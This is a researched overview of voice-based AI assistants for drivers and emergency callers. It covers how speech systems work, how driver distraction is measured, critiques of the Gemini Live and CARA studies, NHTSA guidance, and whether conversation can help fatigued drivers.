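# Voice-based AI assistants for drivers and emergency callers: how people respond and how the assistant should speak

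## What voice assistants do in cars and on emergency calls

A voice assistant is software that a person talks to and that answers in speech. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) traces simple forms of it in cars back to 1996, when Mercedes-Benz introduced Linguatronic, a hands-free voice control for the car's telephone. In 2001 IBM developed the Artificial Passenger, which would chat, tell jokes and change the radio station to keep a tired driver awake. But computers of the time could not reliably follow free speech, so most cars used fixed commands that the driver had to memorise.

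Large language models removed much of that limit. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, and developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. With a microphone and a loudspeaker, they can hold an unscripted conversation. Technology companies and carmakers now offer assistants of this kind to drivers, and automated voices have begun to take some emergency calls in places such as New Orleans.

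Scripted voices, which play messages written in advance, are older than language models and still common. Much of the best evidence on how a machine should speak comes from them or from human dispatchers. It is often unclear whether this evidence applies to language models.

### How a spoken exchange works

Suppose a driver asks for a café on the route with easy parking. Many assistants handle the request with a cascaded system, a chain of separate programs:

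1. One program decides that the driver has finished speaking, usually by waiting for a short silence.
2. A speech recogniser turns the recorded sound into text.
3. The language model receives that text, together with the earlier conversation and the developer's standing instructions, and composes a reply. It may first send a query to other software, such as a map, and wait for the result.
4. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

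Every step takes time, and the network adds more if the model runs in a distant data centre. Engineers reduce the delay by overlapping the steps, so that the synthesiser speaks the first sentence while the model is still generating the second. It is harder to shorten the silence the assistant waits for before treating the speaker as finished. A shorter wait speeds up the exchange but makes the assistant more likely to interrupt people who pause to think. The right length is especially hard to set when drivers break off mid-sentence to check a junction or callers sob between words.

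Mishearing happens at the second step. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier research that voice commands are prone to error in noisy surroundings. According to OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay*, voice quality also depends on the vehicle's microphones, speakers and echo cancellation, which removes the assistant's own voice from the microphone signal. In a cascaded system, a recognition error is hard to correct later. If the recogniser writes "Fifth Street" for "Fifteenth Street", the language model receives only the text, so it cannot check the street name against the audio and will compose a fluent answer about the wrong street. The obvious remedy is to read the address back to the user, though this adds another turn to the conversation.

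The recogniser also discards prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and emotional tone of speech. It transcribes "I'm fine" the same way whether the speaker is cheerful or weeping. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) point out in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* that a cascaded system therefore cannot act on how the speaker sounds. It could do so only if its designer added a separate program to label the speaker's tone.

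A speech-to-speech model works without a transcript. An audio encoder converts the incoming sound into strings of numbers, the language model processes them directly, and its output is converted back into sound. Passing data between fewer components can make the reply faster, and the speaker's tone can, at least in principle, influence it. The model still has to detect when the user has finished speaking, and it can still mishear. Such errors may be harder to trace afterwards, because the system may not produce a written record of what it heard.

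A model that can detect distress in a caller's voice may not act on it. Bartelds and colleagues had four commercial speech-to-speech systems, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, play a 911 dispatcher who calls back after a dropped call. The caller, a synthetic voice, cried while insisting that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call as routine in all five runs, as they did with a calm caller. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, three of the four reliably detected it. The test was small, with only five runs and artificial voices.

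Bartelds and colleagues report two explanations from earlier work. The first is that developers build these models on top of text-only ones, and the new models keep the older ones' reliance on words. The second is that much of the information about tone disappears in the later stages of the encoder, and the model ignores the rest when it composes a reply.

### The driver

The basic argument for using speech in a car is that the driver's eyes and hands are busy. Multiple resources theory, a standard account of divided attention, holds that two tasks interfere less when they use different channels, such as sight and hearing. But Bond and colleagues also cite evidence that attending to and remembering words can disturb the visual processing that driving requires.

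SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, based on how much the driver still has to do. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both. At both of these levels the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to correct the car at any moment. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car does not need a person to take over within the area and conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 car would not need one anywhere.

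A takeover request is a message that tells the driver to resume control. It matters most at Level 3, where the driver may have been reading or chatting a few seconds earlier and has to work out what is happening on the road before acting. An assistant that had been making pleasant conversation now has to get the driver's full attention.

Findings from one level of driving automation do not necessarily hold at another. In one study that Bond and colleagues describe, people preferred a conversational robot in the car and called it friendly and natural, but they were in a fully automated vehicle and had no driving to do. Level 0, which has no driving automation, is still the most common level worldwide.

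### The emergency caller

People who call an emergency number are usually frightened, short of time and without medical training. Procedures differ between countries and services, but a medical call generally has four stages.

The call-taker first establishes the location, because an ambulance can't set out without an address, though it can leave before the problem is known. Mobile phones often transmit an estimated position, but this may not include the floor or flat.

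The call-taker then asks what has happened, whether the patient is awake and whether the patient is breathing normally, commonly following a fixed protocol. The answers determine how urgent the call is and what kind of help is needed. Dispatch (sending a crew) often begins while the questions continue, and in larger centres a different person handles it.

Finally, the caller gets instructions to follow until the crew arrives. If the patient's heart has stopped, these may include dispatcher-assisted CPR, in which a bystander gives chest compressions while the dispatcher guides them over the phone.

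The stages place different demands on a voice. For the location, exact hearing matters most. A panicking person must be able to answer the questions in a word or two. The instructions must get a stranger to start and keep doing something physically hard and frightening. The caller's tone also carries information throughout. Bartelds and colleagues cite research in which callers' distress was associated with patients' outcomes, and suggest that taking distress into account could improve triage, the sorting of cases by urgency.

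A way of speaking that works in a car may be quite wrong on an emergency call, and vice versa. Conversation competes with driving, and an assistant can nearly always stay silent without harm except when it needs to give a warning or ask the driver to take over. Emergency calls are handled through conversation, so silence wastes time.

### Speech style and its effects

Speech style includes wording, politeness, length, timing and prosody. A call-taker who wants chest compressions could say "Push hard on the middle of his chest" or "Could you try pressing on his chest for me, please?" The second is worded differently, more polite and longer. The call-taker could say either sentence immediately or after two more questions, and with brisk or soothing prosody. An experiment that compares a "friendly" voice with a "formal" one may change all of these at once, in which case it can't show which one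 made the difference.

Researchers also measure different effects, so "better" can mean different things. Distraction is both visual (the time a driver's eyes spend off the road) and mental (cognitive load, or how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up). Liking is whether people enjoy the assistant or would choose it again. Trust is useful only when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is. Compliance means doing what the voice asks, even if the instruction is wrong, so correct action needs a separate measure.

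These effects do not always occur together. In a 2023 experiment that Monk and colleagues summarise, a voice-operated driving mode produced the lowest visual demand of several interfaces, and drivers rated it the least distracting, but it did not consistently lower their cognitive load compared with operating the device by hand. Monk and colleagues add that voice systems may even increase cognitive load while reducing glances, and that the added load can impair hazard detection. A designer who measured only glances or drivers' opinions would have missed the effect on cognitive load. The experiment predates language-model assistants in cars, but the same caution about measurement applies to them. Human-factors researchers have known since at least the 1990s that people often prefer a design because it is novel, familiar or takes little effort, even when they perform better with another.

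### Do people treat a talking machine as a person?

The classic explanation for why a machine's politeness matters is that people treat computers as social actors, an idea Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber put forward in 1994. In their best-known experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. They acted as if to spare its feelings, though they would have denied that it had any. An earlier sign of this tendency came from ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by simple pattern-matching and still gave users a sense that it understood them.

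Monk and colleagues review studies from 2024 and 2025 in which people's responses to AI systems can differ from their responses to other people, especially as the systems become more sophisticated and human-like. On the "mindlessness" account, social responses are automatic, and a few human cues such as a voice are enough to trigger them. On the competing "machine heuristic" account, people apply general beliefs about machines, for instance that they are accurate and objective but have no emotions. Newer models combine the two, with a person's beliefs, past experience and situation determining which kind of response occurs.

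If people respond to voices automatically, the words and tone that work for a human dispatcher should mostly work for a synthetic voice. If they instead reason from beliefs about machines, a synthetic "I'm here with you" may comfort a caller less than the same words from a person, while callers may defer to a synthetic instruction more than they should. Findings about human speakers are therefore a reasonable first guess about a language model, but they need to be tested with one before anyone relies on them.

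### Which assistants are in cars in late 2026

Google's Gemini has the widest potential reach. In November 2025 it began to replace Google Assistant on Android Auto, the system that shows a phone's apps on the car's screen. *Gemini is here for Android Auto* (Kim, 2025) announced the launch in 45 languages, with a test version of Gemini Live, a mode for continuous open-ended conversation. Monk and colleagues found that Gemini Live imposed about as much cognitive load on public roads as a hands-free phone call. *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android* (Kim, 2026) described Gemini as "widely available" on Android Auto by May 2026 and counted more than 250 million compatible cars, whether or not their drivers use it.

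Google also supplies software that runs in the car without a phone. Agnihotri (2026), in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, announced in April that Gemini would come to these cars too, starting with English in the United States. In these cars, the assistant can turn up the heating when a driver complains of the cold and use the manufacturer's manual to answer questions.

Amazon sells the technology behind its Alexa+ assistant to carmakers, who build their own assistants on it. BMW was the first to do so. According to BMW Group's *Milestone in in-car speech interaction thanks to AI integration* (2026), the first updates for existing iX3 cars are due at the end of May, starting in Germany and the United States. Further models are due in the second half of the year.

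ChatGPT arrived in spring 2026 through CarPlay, Apple's counterpart to Android Auto. *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT to CarPlay for Hands-Free Voice Conversations* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that Apple requires chatbots in CarPlay to work mainly by voice and says they should not answer questions with text or pictures. OpenAI states that ChatGPT in CarPlay cannot use maps, live location or vehicle information and cannot control the car, so it can only hold conversations. Microsoft also offers its Copilot assistant by voice in CarPlay.

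Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, started with similar limits but has since lost many of them. It could not control any vehicle functions when Tesla added it in July 2025. Tesla's summer 2026 release notes, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update*, list phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox among the things it can now control. By September, subscribers to its most expensive plan could also ask it from the driver's seat to manage their calendars, order food and prepare work documents, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026).

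## Measuring how much a conversation distracts a driver

Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they estimate how much of it a conversation takes from driving. They measure things that should change when attention runs short: how reliably a driver notices a signal, where the driver looks, how steadily the car holds its lane, and how hard the driver finds the task. These measures often give conflicting results. For example, when Monk and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Live on public roads, drivers' glances at the car's screen were shortest during a memory test that few people would think safe to do while driving.

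### The detection response task

The standard test of cognitive load in a car is the detection response task. The driver wears a small vibrating device on the shoulder or collarbone and a switch on one finger. The device buzzes at irregular intervals of three to five seconds, and the driver presses the switch each time. A press between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the start of the buzz counts as a hit, and anything else counts as a miss. Noticing the buzz takes a little attention, so if driving and talking leave the driver with little to spare, more presses will come late or not at all.

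Some versions replace the buzz with a small light. If the task being tested involves a screen, drivers may miss the light just because they are looking at the screen. A buzz avoids this problem but has other drawbacks. Ranney, Baldwin and colleagues (2019), in *Detection Response Task Evaluation for Driver Distraction Measurement for Auditory-Vocal Tasks*, tested 192 people for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. In a driving simulator, people responded to the buzz more slowly, less accurately and less consistently than to a light near the centre of their view.

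A miss rate is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers compare it with miss rates on tasks of known difficulty. In the n-back task, the driver hears a series of digits and, after each one, repeats the digit that came one earlier (1-back) or two earlier (2-back). Ranney and colleagues treat 1-back as an acceptable load for a driver and 2-back as too much. In the operation span task, another benchmark, the driver judges whether an equation such as "6/3 + 1 = 3" is correct, then hears a short word. After two to five such rounds, the driver recalls the words in order.

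The test's weakness is that its results may not predict crashes. Ranney and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no statistics connected attentional load with the likelihood of a crash. Drivers expect the buzz and have been told to respond to it, but they don't expect the car ahead to stop suddenly, and the sight of it growing rapidly in the windscreen may trigger braking almost automatically.

The researchers had people follow a simulated car at 50 miles per hour while doing n-back tasks. The extra mental load did not change how quickly drivers braked, on average, when the car's brake lights came on. When the car stopped without brake lights, drivers under load braked slightly later. But the drivers followed at different distances, which also affected how quickly they braked, so the researchers could not draw a firm conclusion.

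### Glances away from the road

In 2013 NHTSA published voluntary guidelines for tasks that drivers do by looking at and touching built-in screens. As Monk and colleagues summarise them, a single glance away from the road should last no more than two seconds, and a whole task should take no more than 12 seconds of looking away. At least 85% of drivers tested must meet the 12-second limit. The car industry's own guidelines, from 2006, allow 20 seconds per task.

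Monk and colleagues note that nobody has directly linked total glance time to crash risk. The total also grows with the length of the task. A driver who glances at a map for half a second every ten seconds will reach 12 seconds after four minutes without ever looking away for long. Long glances are the dangerous ones, and an average doesn't show them. A mean of 0.7 seconds can still include a few glances of three seconds.

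Glance limits also do not measure mental distraction. *Is the Technology in Your Car Driving You to Distraction* (2017) points out that a driver can look at the road and still not attend to what matters there. A voice assistant would be expected to pass a glance test, and passing shows only that it does not draw the driver's eyes away from the road.

### Lane keeping and drivers' ratings

In simulators, researchers often record how far the car wanders from its average position in the lane and how much its speed varies. These measures are good for detecting when drivers look down, because the car drifts when they aren't watching the road, but they are much less reliable for detecting distraction from conversation. Steering along a straight road is close to automatic for an experienced driver, and experiments have sometimes found that mental load leaves lane keeping unchanged or makes it steadier.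 Monk and colleagues cite other experiments in which talking made control of the car more variable, especially when the driving was demanding. A steady lane position is therefore weak evidence that the driver is paying attention.

Drivers' ratings of their own workload are the easiest measure to collect. The usual questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, has six questions on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. It can pick up irritation that no sensor would detect. But drivers cannot report what they failed to notice, and a pleasant conversation may not feel like work even when it distracts them.

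Researchers also measure heart rate and pupil size. Ranney and colleagues found that average heart rate rose with mental load both in the simulator and in a parked car, but heart rate variability gave inconsistent results.

### Gemini Live on public roads

Monk and colleagues had people drive a Chevrolet Trailblazer for about 72 minutes around Bowie, Maryland. The route avoided highways and heavy traffic, and its top speed limit was 45 miles per hour. All the drivers already used a voice assistant at least three times a week. They wore eye-tracking glasses and the vibrating device, and did five tasks in an order that varied from driver to driver:

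- following the route on the car's screen, with spoken directions switched off
- talking to an experimenter on a hands-free phone call
- asking Gemini Live one question and hearing the answer (single-turn)
- holding a conversation of at least two exchanges with Gemini Live (multi-turn)
- doing the operation span task

The map stayed on the screen throughout. The researchers counted glances at the screen as off the road, but left out those made while the car was coming to a stop.

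| Task | Share of buzzes missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen | Approximate length of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual navigation only | 0.287 | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 5 min |
| Hands-free call | 0.431 | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 1.5 min |
| Gemini Live, single-turn | 0.445 | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 35 s |
| Gemini Live, multi-turn | 0.430 | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | just over 2 min |
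| Operation span (memory) | 0.523 | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 6 min |

Drivers missed significantly more buzzes in every talking task than with navigation alone. They took an average of 0.886 seconds to press the switch with navigation alone, 0.989 seconds during a multi-turn conversation and 1.034 seconds during the memory task, but the phone call and the single question did not slow them significantly. Load did not increase as conversations went on, at least over the 14 exchanges or six minutes for which there was enough data.

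The average glances were all far below two seconds. Total glance times are harder to interpret because the tasks differed so much in length. Only the single question met NHTSA's 12-second criterion. The multi-turn conversation averaged 10.1 seconds but failed because too many drivers went over the limit. Both it and the phone call met the industry's 20-second criterion.

As a share of task time, however, drivers looked at the screen for about 16% of a single-turn exchange, about 8% of a multi-turn conversation and between 5% and 6% of the time with navigation alone. Starting Gemini Live took two taps on the screen, which probably explains much of this. According to Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car*, drivers start and stop a Live conversation by voice in the released version, so the visual demand may now be lower.

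The memory task shows why the measures should be used together, since it would seem the safest task if judged by glances alone but produced the highest miss rate. Drivers' glances at the screen were shortest during this task, and they looked at the road for an average of 19 seconds between glances.

At one buzz every four seconds, a driver would get 45 buzzes in three minutes. With navigation alone, the driver would miss about 13 of them (45 × 0.287). While talking to Gemini Live, the driver would miss about 19 (45 × 0.430), which is about six more.

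The extra misses measure load, and nobody has worked out how often load leads to crashes. They should not be read as six missed hazards or as a 50% rise in the risk of a crash. The buzz on the collarbone is faint, and ignoring it has no consequences. Drivers following a map missed 29% of the buzzes, but they plainly did not miss 29% of the cars and traffic lights. A press 2.6 seconds after the buzz also counts as a miss, even though the driver noticed it. And a lapse of attention leads to a crash only if something dangerous happens during it and neither the driver nor anyone else corrects the mistake in time.

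### How far the study supports its conclusion

Monk and colleagues conclude that voice-based language-model assistants place demands on drivers comparable to "established, low-risk hands-free benchmarks", and that this supports "their safe deployment". Google paid for the study, helped to plan it, supplied a pre-release version of Gemini Live and had a say in the decision to publish. Two of the five authors work for Google, and the other three work for Exponent, a consulting firm that Google hired to assess the product. These ties are a reason to check the conclusion against the measurements, though they don't make the measurements wrong. Parts of the conclusion are stronger than the measurements support.

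The high miss rate in every task is a problem because, as Monk and colleagues point out, response times alone are not enough to compare tasks when drivers miss more than 20% of the signals. Drivers passed that level even in the easiest condition, so the argument depends mostly on the misses. The easiest condition also required more than plain driving. People had to follow a map by eye without spoken directions, which some of them may have found unnatural. Compared with driving a familiar road, a conversation could therefore add more load than the study suggests.

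The paper also places both kinds of Gemini Live use below the memory task in cognitive load. The miss rates support this for multi-turn conversation but not for the single question. The single question's miss rate was about eight percentage points lower than the memory task's, but the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because a 35-second exchange contains only about nine buzzes, which makes the estimate noisy. Response times did not differ significantly between the memory task and either use of Gemini Live.

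The study also does not establish that talking to Gemini Live is equivalent to a phone call. It found no significant difference, which is a weaker result. To show equivalence, researchers would choose in advance the largest difference they were willing to ignore, then show that the true difference was very probably smaller. Drivers missed 1.4 percentage points more buzzes during a single-turn exchange than on the phone, and the t-statistic of 0.47 implies a standard error of about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 4 points fewer misses to 7 points more. Drivers missed 14 points more buzzes on the phone than during navigation, so the data are compatible with a single-turn exchange adding as much as about 21 points.

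Monk and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the detection response task. It separates very easy tasks from very hard ones well, but it is less sensitive to differences between moderately difficult tasks, such as the phone call and the assistant conversation.

It is unclear how many drivers the results describe. The researchers recruited 32 people to reach a target of 24 and excluded six, which leaves 26. But their breakdown by age and sex, three women and three men in each of four age groups, adds up to 24, and according to the abstract, all 32 completed the tasks. The researchers also replaced unusable test trials with practice trials, and they had only practice data for some drivers who ran out of time.

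The drivers' ratings match the other measures less closely than the paper suggests. The median rating for mental demand was the lowest possible for navigation, the phone call and Gemini Live, even though the miss rate was 1.5 times as high during the phone call and Gemini Live as during navigation. Only the memory task felt demanding. Eleven drivers disagreed that Gemini Live took the same mental effort as a phone call, and six of them said it took more.

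The test conditions probably exaggerated the distraction in some ways and understated it in others. Drivers had to talk when the experimenter told them to, whereas in ordinary use they could wait for a red light or a quiet stretch of road. But the oldest drivers were 60, the roads were calm, and the experimenter could interrupt a task when traffic became difficult. When a student driver stopped abruptly in front of the test car, the experimenter paused the conversation until the participant felt ready to continue. The study therefore provides little evidence about the most important case, when something goes wrong mid-conversation.

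On quiet roads, talking to Gemini Live puts more mental load on a driver than following a map does, and about as much as a phone call, give or take several percentage points. Whether that is safe depends on whether phone calls are safe, which researchers have disagreed about for more than twenty years.

### Impairment in experiments

Experiments consistently find that conversation impairs driving. In a 2018 meta-analysis by Jeff Caird and colleagues, cited by Monk and colleagues, drivers who were talking reacted more slowly to hazards and detected fewer objects at the edge of their view. The effects were moderate and about the same whether the other person was on the phone or in the car. Other experiments found that speaking interferes with driving more than listening does.

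David Strayer and his colleagues at the University of Utah produced most of the evidence on talking to machines, with funding from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to American motoring clubs. They combined several measures into a five-point scale of cognitive load, with plain driving at 1 and the operation span task at 5. Listening to the radio or an audiobook scored near the bottom. A phone conversation scored about 2.3, according to the foundation's summary (2015).

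Dictating replies to messages reached level 3, even when an experimenter secretly typed in the driver's words so that the system never misheard. The 2014 version of Apple's Siri scored above 4. It gave different responses to seemingly identical commands, and drivers had to start again after a mistake. Two drivers crashed in the simulator while using it. Siri's higher score suggests that much of the load came from dealing with errors. Using a synthetic voice instead of a human one to read the messages out made no consistent difference to load.

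In the largest of these studies, *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2015), 257 people drove ten new cars around a residential part of Salt Lake City at up to 25 miles per hour, using the cars' scripted voice commands to call contacts, dial numbers and tune the radio. The average load was 3.34, ranging from 2.37 to 4.57 across the systems. Drivers then took the cars home for five days to practise. This helped somewhat, with reaction times falling by 9% during voice tasks and 3.5% in plain driving, but the systems that were hard at the start were still hard at the end. Reaction times also rose with age, by 18% in plain driving and by 30% during voice tasks.

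The best-known result concerns what happened after the driver had finished. Strayer and colleagues grouped the reaction times by how long ago the voice task had ended, in steps of three seconds, and fitted a curve to the averages:

reaction time ≈ 806 × n^(−0.188) milliseconds

where n is the number of the three-second step. The curve gives 806 milliseconds for the first three seconds after a task, about 595 for the period from 12 to 15 seconds, and about 533 for the period from 24 to 27 seconds. Drivers remained significantly slower than in plain driving for 27 seconds, in which a car at 25 miles per hour covers about 300 metres.

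Most of the recovery came early in the 27 seconds. The researchers estimated that the load had dropped to level 4 after about six seconds, to level 3 after nine and to level 2, which is already below a phone conversation, after fifteen. With 257 drivers, even a small delay is statistically detectable, so 27 seconds is when the effect became too small to detect, not the end of a dangerous period. The drivers also knew that another instruction was coming and may have kept some attention on that.

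Distraction does seem to linger after a task ends, though. In the simulator study by Ranney and colleagues, drivers took 1.54 seconds to brake while tuning a radio by hand, 1.38 seconds in the gaps between tuning, and 1.23 seconds in drives with no radio task. The researchers attributed the delay in the gaps to the task the driver had just completed.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. An assistant that understands ordinary speech should spare drivers much of the repetition and exact phrasing that made the 2015 systems tiring. Cooper, Ingebretsen and Strayer (2014), from the Utah group, concluded in *Mental Workload of Common Voice-Based Vehicle Interactions across Six Different Vehicle Systems* that some tasks on a well-made system may be no more distracting than listening to the radio. But a language model lends itself to longer and more complicated exchanges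 than "tune to 98.3 FM", and better speech recognition does not remove the effort of thinking about what to say.

### No added risk on real roads

In naturalistic studies, researchers fit cameras and sensors to people's cars or lorries, record ordinary driving for months, and compare what drivers were doing just before a crash or near-crash with what they were doing at other times. Monk and colleagues cite several such studies, published between 2006 and 2024, that found no increase in risk when drivers talked on a hands-free phone or to a passenger. Looking at or handling a phone did raise the risk. Gregory Fitch, one of the two Google researchers who co-wrote the Gemini Live study, also co-wrote two of the naturalistic studies it relies on.

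The usual explanation for the conflict, and the one Monk and colleagues consider likely, is that drivers compensate. They slow down, leave a bigger gap or stop talking when the traffic gets complicated, and they have less freedom to do so in an experiment. This is plausible, but it only covers hazards that a driver can see coming, since there is no time to pause a conversation when a child runs out from between parked cars.

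Drivers also choose when to make a call. If they mostly call on easy roads, calling will look safer than it is, because the driving without calls will include harder conditions. Researchers can try to match periods with and without calls for traffic and type of road, but they cannot match everything that made a driver think it was a good time to talk.

Conversation may also keep tired drivers alert. An average effect of zero could therefore result from conversation helping drivers on an empty motorway at night and distracting them in a busy town. A designer would then want to treat the two situations differently.

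Another explanation is that the experiments measure the wrong thing. If emergency braking is largely automatic, a driver who is slow to press a button may still brake in time. Ranney and colleagues found small effects on braking, which fits this explanation. The explanation applies best to a car looming straight ahead. Noticing a cyclist at a junction, or remembering that the light has changed, probably depends more on the kind of attention that conversation uses.

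The naturalistic studies also have limitations. Crashes are rare, so researchers rely heavily on near-crashes, which they usually find by searching the recordings for hard braking or sudden swerves. This search misses drivers who never noticed a hazard and avoided a crash by luck. Hands-free talk is also harder to identify on video than a phone in the hand. As in the Gemini Live study, a finding of no significant increase can still be compatible with a modest increase.

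The experiments show that conversation almost certainly makes drivers slower to notice things. Based on the road data, this probably does not cause a large rise in crashes, at least during calls that drivers choose to make. But those calls were with other people. An assistant is never busy and never needs to hang up, so drivers may talk to it for longer, or at times when they would not have phoned a friend. If they do, data on past phone calls will be less useful for predicting how assistants affect crash rates.

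### What the US road safety agency has issued

NHTSA planned its distraction guidelines in three phases. It issued the first, for built-in screens and controls, in 2013 and proposed the second, for phones and other portable devices, in 2016. It has never issued the third, which was to cover voice interfaces. Researchers who test voice assistants therefore use the glance limits from the first phase, as Monk and colleagues did, although that phase set no limit on cognitive load.

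Conversation would be hard to fit into such guidelines anyway, because they apply to a "testable task", meaning a sequence of operations with a defined start and end. Ranney and colleagues counted placing a phone call by voice as a testable task but excluded the conversation itself because it has no fixed goal or end. The same is true of an open-ended chat with an assistant. They proposed that voice tasks be required to impose a significantly lower load than the 2-back task. A regulator could apply that limit to samples of conversation without defining where a conversation ends.

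NHTSA has since planned a new study, described in its February notice *Agency Information Collection* (2026). It would test 144 drivers in a simulator, 24 for each of six systems: Android Auto, Apple CarPlay, Google's built-in software and three carmakers' own systems. Each driver would do three common tasks both by voice and on the touchscreen. They would also do one task that only their system offers, by voice alone. NHTSA's example of a task is finding a nearby grocery shop and adding a stop at a petrol station. The researchers would record lane position, speed, glances, pupil size, heart rate and performance on the detection response task.

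In a final drive, an obstruction would suddenly come into view while the driver was using either the voice system or the touchscreen. This part of the study is the most relevant to safety, but its groups would be small. Each driver can be surprised only once, so an even split would leave about 12 people per system for each method. The study should show whether speaking a command is better than tapping it, but it is not designed to measure open-ended conversation.

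Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supported the study but asked for several changes, including a baseline drive with no secondary task. The notice does not describe one, and without it the results might show that voice is better than touch but not how much worse it is than simply driving. NHTSA's earlier work, including *In-Vehicle Voice Control Interface Evaluation* (2020), had used such a baseline. Consumer Reports also wanted drivers to rate their own workload, to reveal tasks that feel easy but take up a lot of attention.

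It also objected that the conditions were too favourable, since drivers would use systems they already knew and the researchers would record mistakes during training, before the test drives began. Yet NHTSA's earlier research had found frequent errors in everyday use, and repeating or abandoning a failed command may itself be distracting. In a follow-up, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction*, NHTSA reported that it had received four comments, said it had made improvements in response but did not list them, and said it would send the plan to the Office of Management and Budget for approval.

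## When conversation helps a driver

On a long, empty motorway, a driver often has attention to spare. The road changes little, steering takes almost no thought, and alertness fades after a while. Researchers call this passive fatigue. It comes from having too little to do, unlike ordinary sleepiness, which comes from lack of sleep or a late hour. A person driving home at midnight may well have both.

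Conversation takes mental effort, which distracts a driver at a busy junction but might relieve passive fatigue. According to the underload explanation, an undemanding task lowers arousal (the body's general level of activation) until the driver stops noticing things, and a moderate second task raises it again. Talking works well as the second task because it leaves the eyes and hands free.

The Yerkes–Dodson law, an old generalisation in psychology, holds that performance improves with arousal up to a point and then gets worse. So the same conversation can help a driver on an empty road and become a burden a minute later, when a lorry pulls out. It may also fail to help a driver who is already absorbed in something else. NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) describes two simulator experiments. Answering questions about the driving and receiving takeover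 notifications improved people's monitoring and takeovers when they chose their own side activities, but not when the researchers paid them to solve hard anagrams.

### ChatGPT as a companion

The Virginia Tech study by Bond and colleagues tested free conversation with a language model during manual driving. Forty drivers, average age 24, each made three drives of about 15 minutes in a motion-based simulator. One drive had no voice. In another, a voice spoke scripted lines of sympathy after each of four staged incidents, such as a car cutting in or a child stepping into the road. In the third, drivers heard the same lines and could also talk to CARA, a voice assistant running on GPT-4, by saying "Hey, CARA".

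Driving varied least when CARA was available:

| Variation in | No voice | Scripted voice | CARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration and braking | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Lane position | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

These figures are 15% to 22% lower than with no voice and 11% to 16% lower than with the scripted voice. The researchers calculated 21 driving measures, so one or two could easily differ by chance, but these three differences are strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

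Most drivers also preferred CARA. Of the 39 whose first choice was recorded correctly, 25 chose it, 12 chose no voice and two chose the scripted voice. Drivers rated CARA more competent than the scripted voice (5.03 against 4.29) and felt more emotional trust in it (3.77 against 2.63). Their cognitive trust, meaning confidence in a voice's ability and reliability, was about the same for both (4.82 against 4.64).

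The competence rating is surprisingly high, given that CARA failed to deal adequately with about 35% of requests, partly because of lost connections, recognition errors and missing links to navigation and music. None of the drivers had used ChatGPT's voice mode while driving before, so novelty may have made their ratings more generous.

Drivers made 251 remarks and requests besides their replies to the scripted lines. Of these, 98 were general questions, such as what degree an astronaut needs. Another 63 were about the drive, and 19 of those asked what to do. Drivers asked whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead, whether to go around some people and whether it was all right to honk.

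CARA had no sound basis for answering such questions because it had no camera images or live information about the road. Its standing instructions listed the kinds of incident to expect, but it could not detect one unless the driver mentioned it. A hidden operator, however, played the scripted lines in CARA's voice just after each incident. When CARA seemed to complain that the car in front had not moved at a green light, the driver had good reason to think it could see the road. Bond and colleagues do not report how it answered the 19 requests.

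### What steadier driving can mean

Bond and colleagues conclude that assistants like CARA could make driving safer. The steadier driving is weak evidence for this, because cognitive load can also make drivers keep a steadier position in their lane.

Li, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Is Improved Lane Keeping during Cognitive Load Caused by Increased Physical Arousal*, studied how cognitive load can improve lane keeping. In a simulator, 27 drivers followed a car at a constant 55 km/h while doing n-back memory tasks. During the hardest version, their arousal rose and their gaze narrowed towards the centre of the road. They then made more small steering corrections, after which their lane position became steadier. The researchers concluded that arousal and gaze probably both contributed. A narrower gaze may help drivers follow a lane, but it doesn't help them spot a pedestrian at the kerb.

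In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025), 24 people in a simulator had to brake whenever a particular sign appeared. In stretches where they had come to expect distracting signs as well, they braked more slowly, even when no distracting sign was present, but kept their lane more precisely. The distraction was visual, so the experiment did not directly test the effects of conversation, but it shows that drivers can hold their lane more steadily and still be slower to brake.

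The cognitive control hypothesis explains why the two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, Engstrom, Markkula and Victor (2017) propose that cognitive load impairs the parts of driving that need deliberate control but does not affect, or even improves, the well-practised, automatic parts. Load would then impair the response to an unusual hazard but not lane keeping on a straight road. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* cites an experiment that fits this hypothesis, in which load made lane keeping worse when the researchers added unpredictable gusts of wind.

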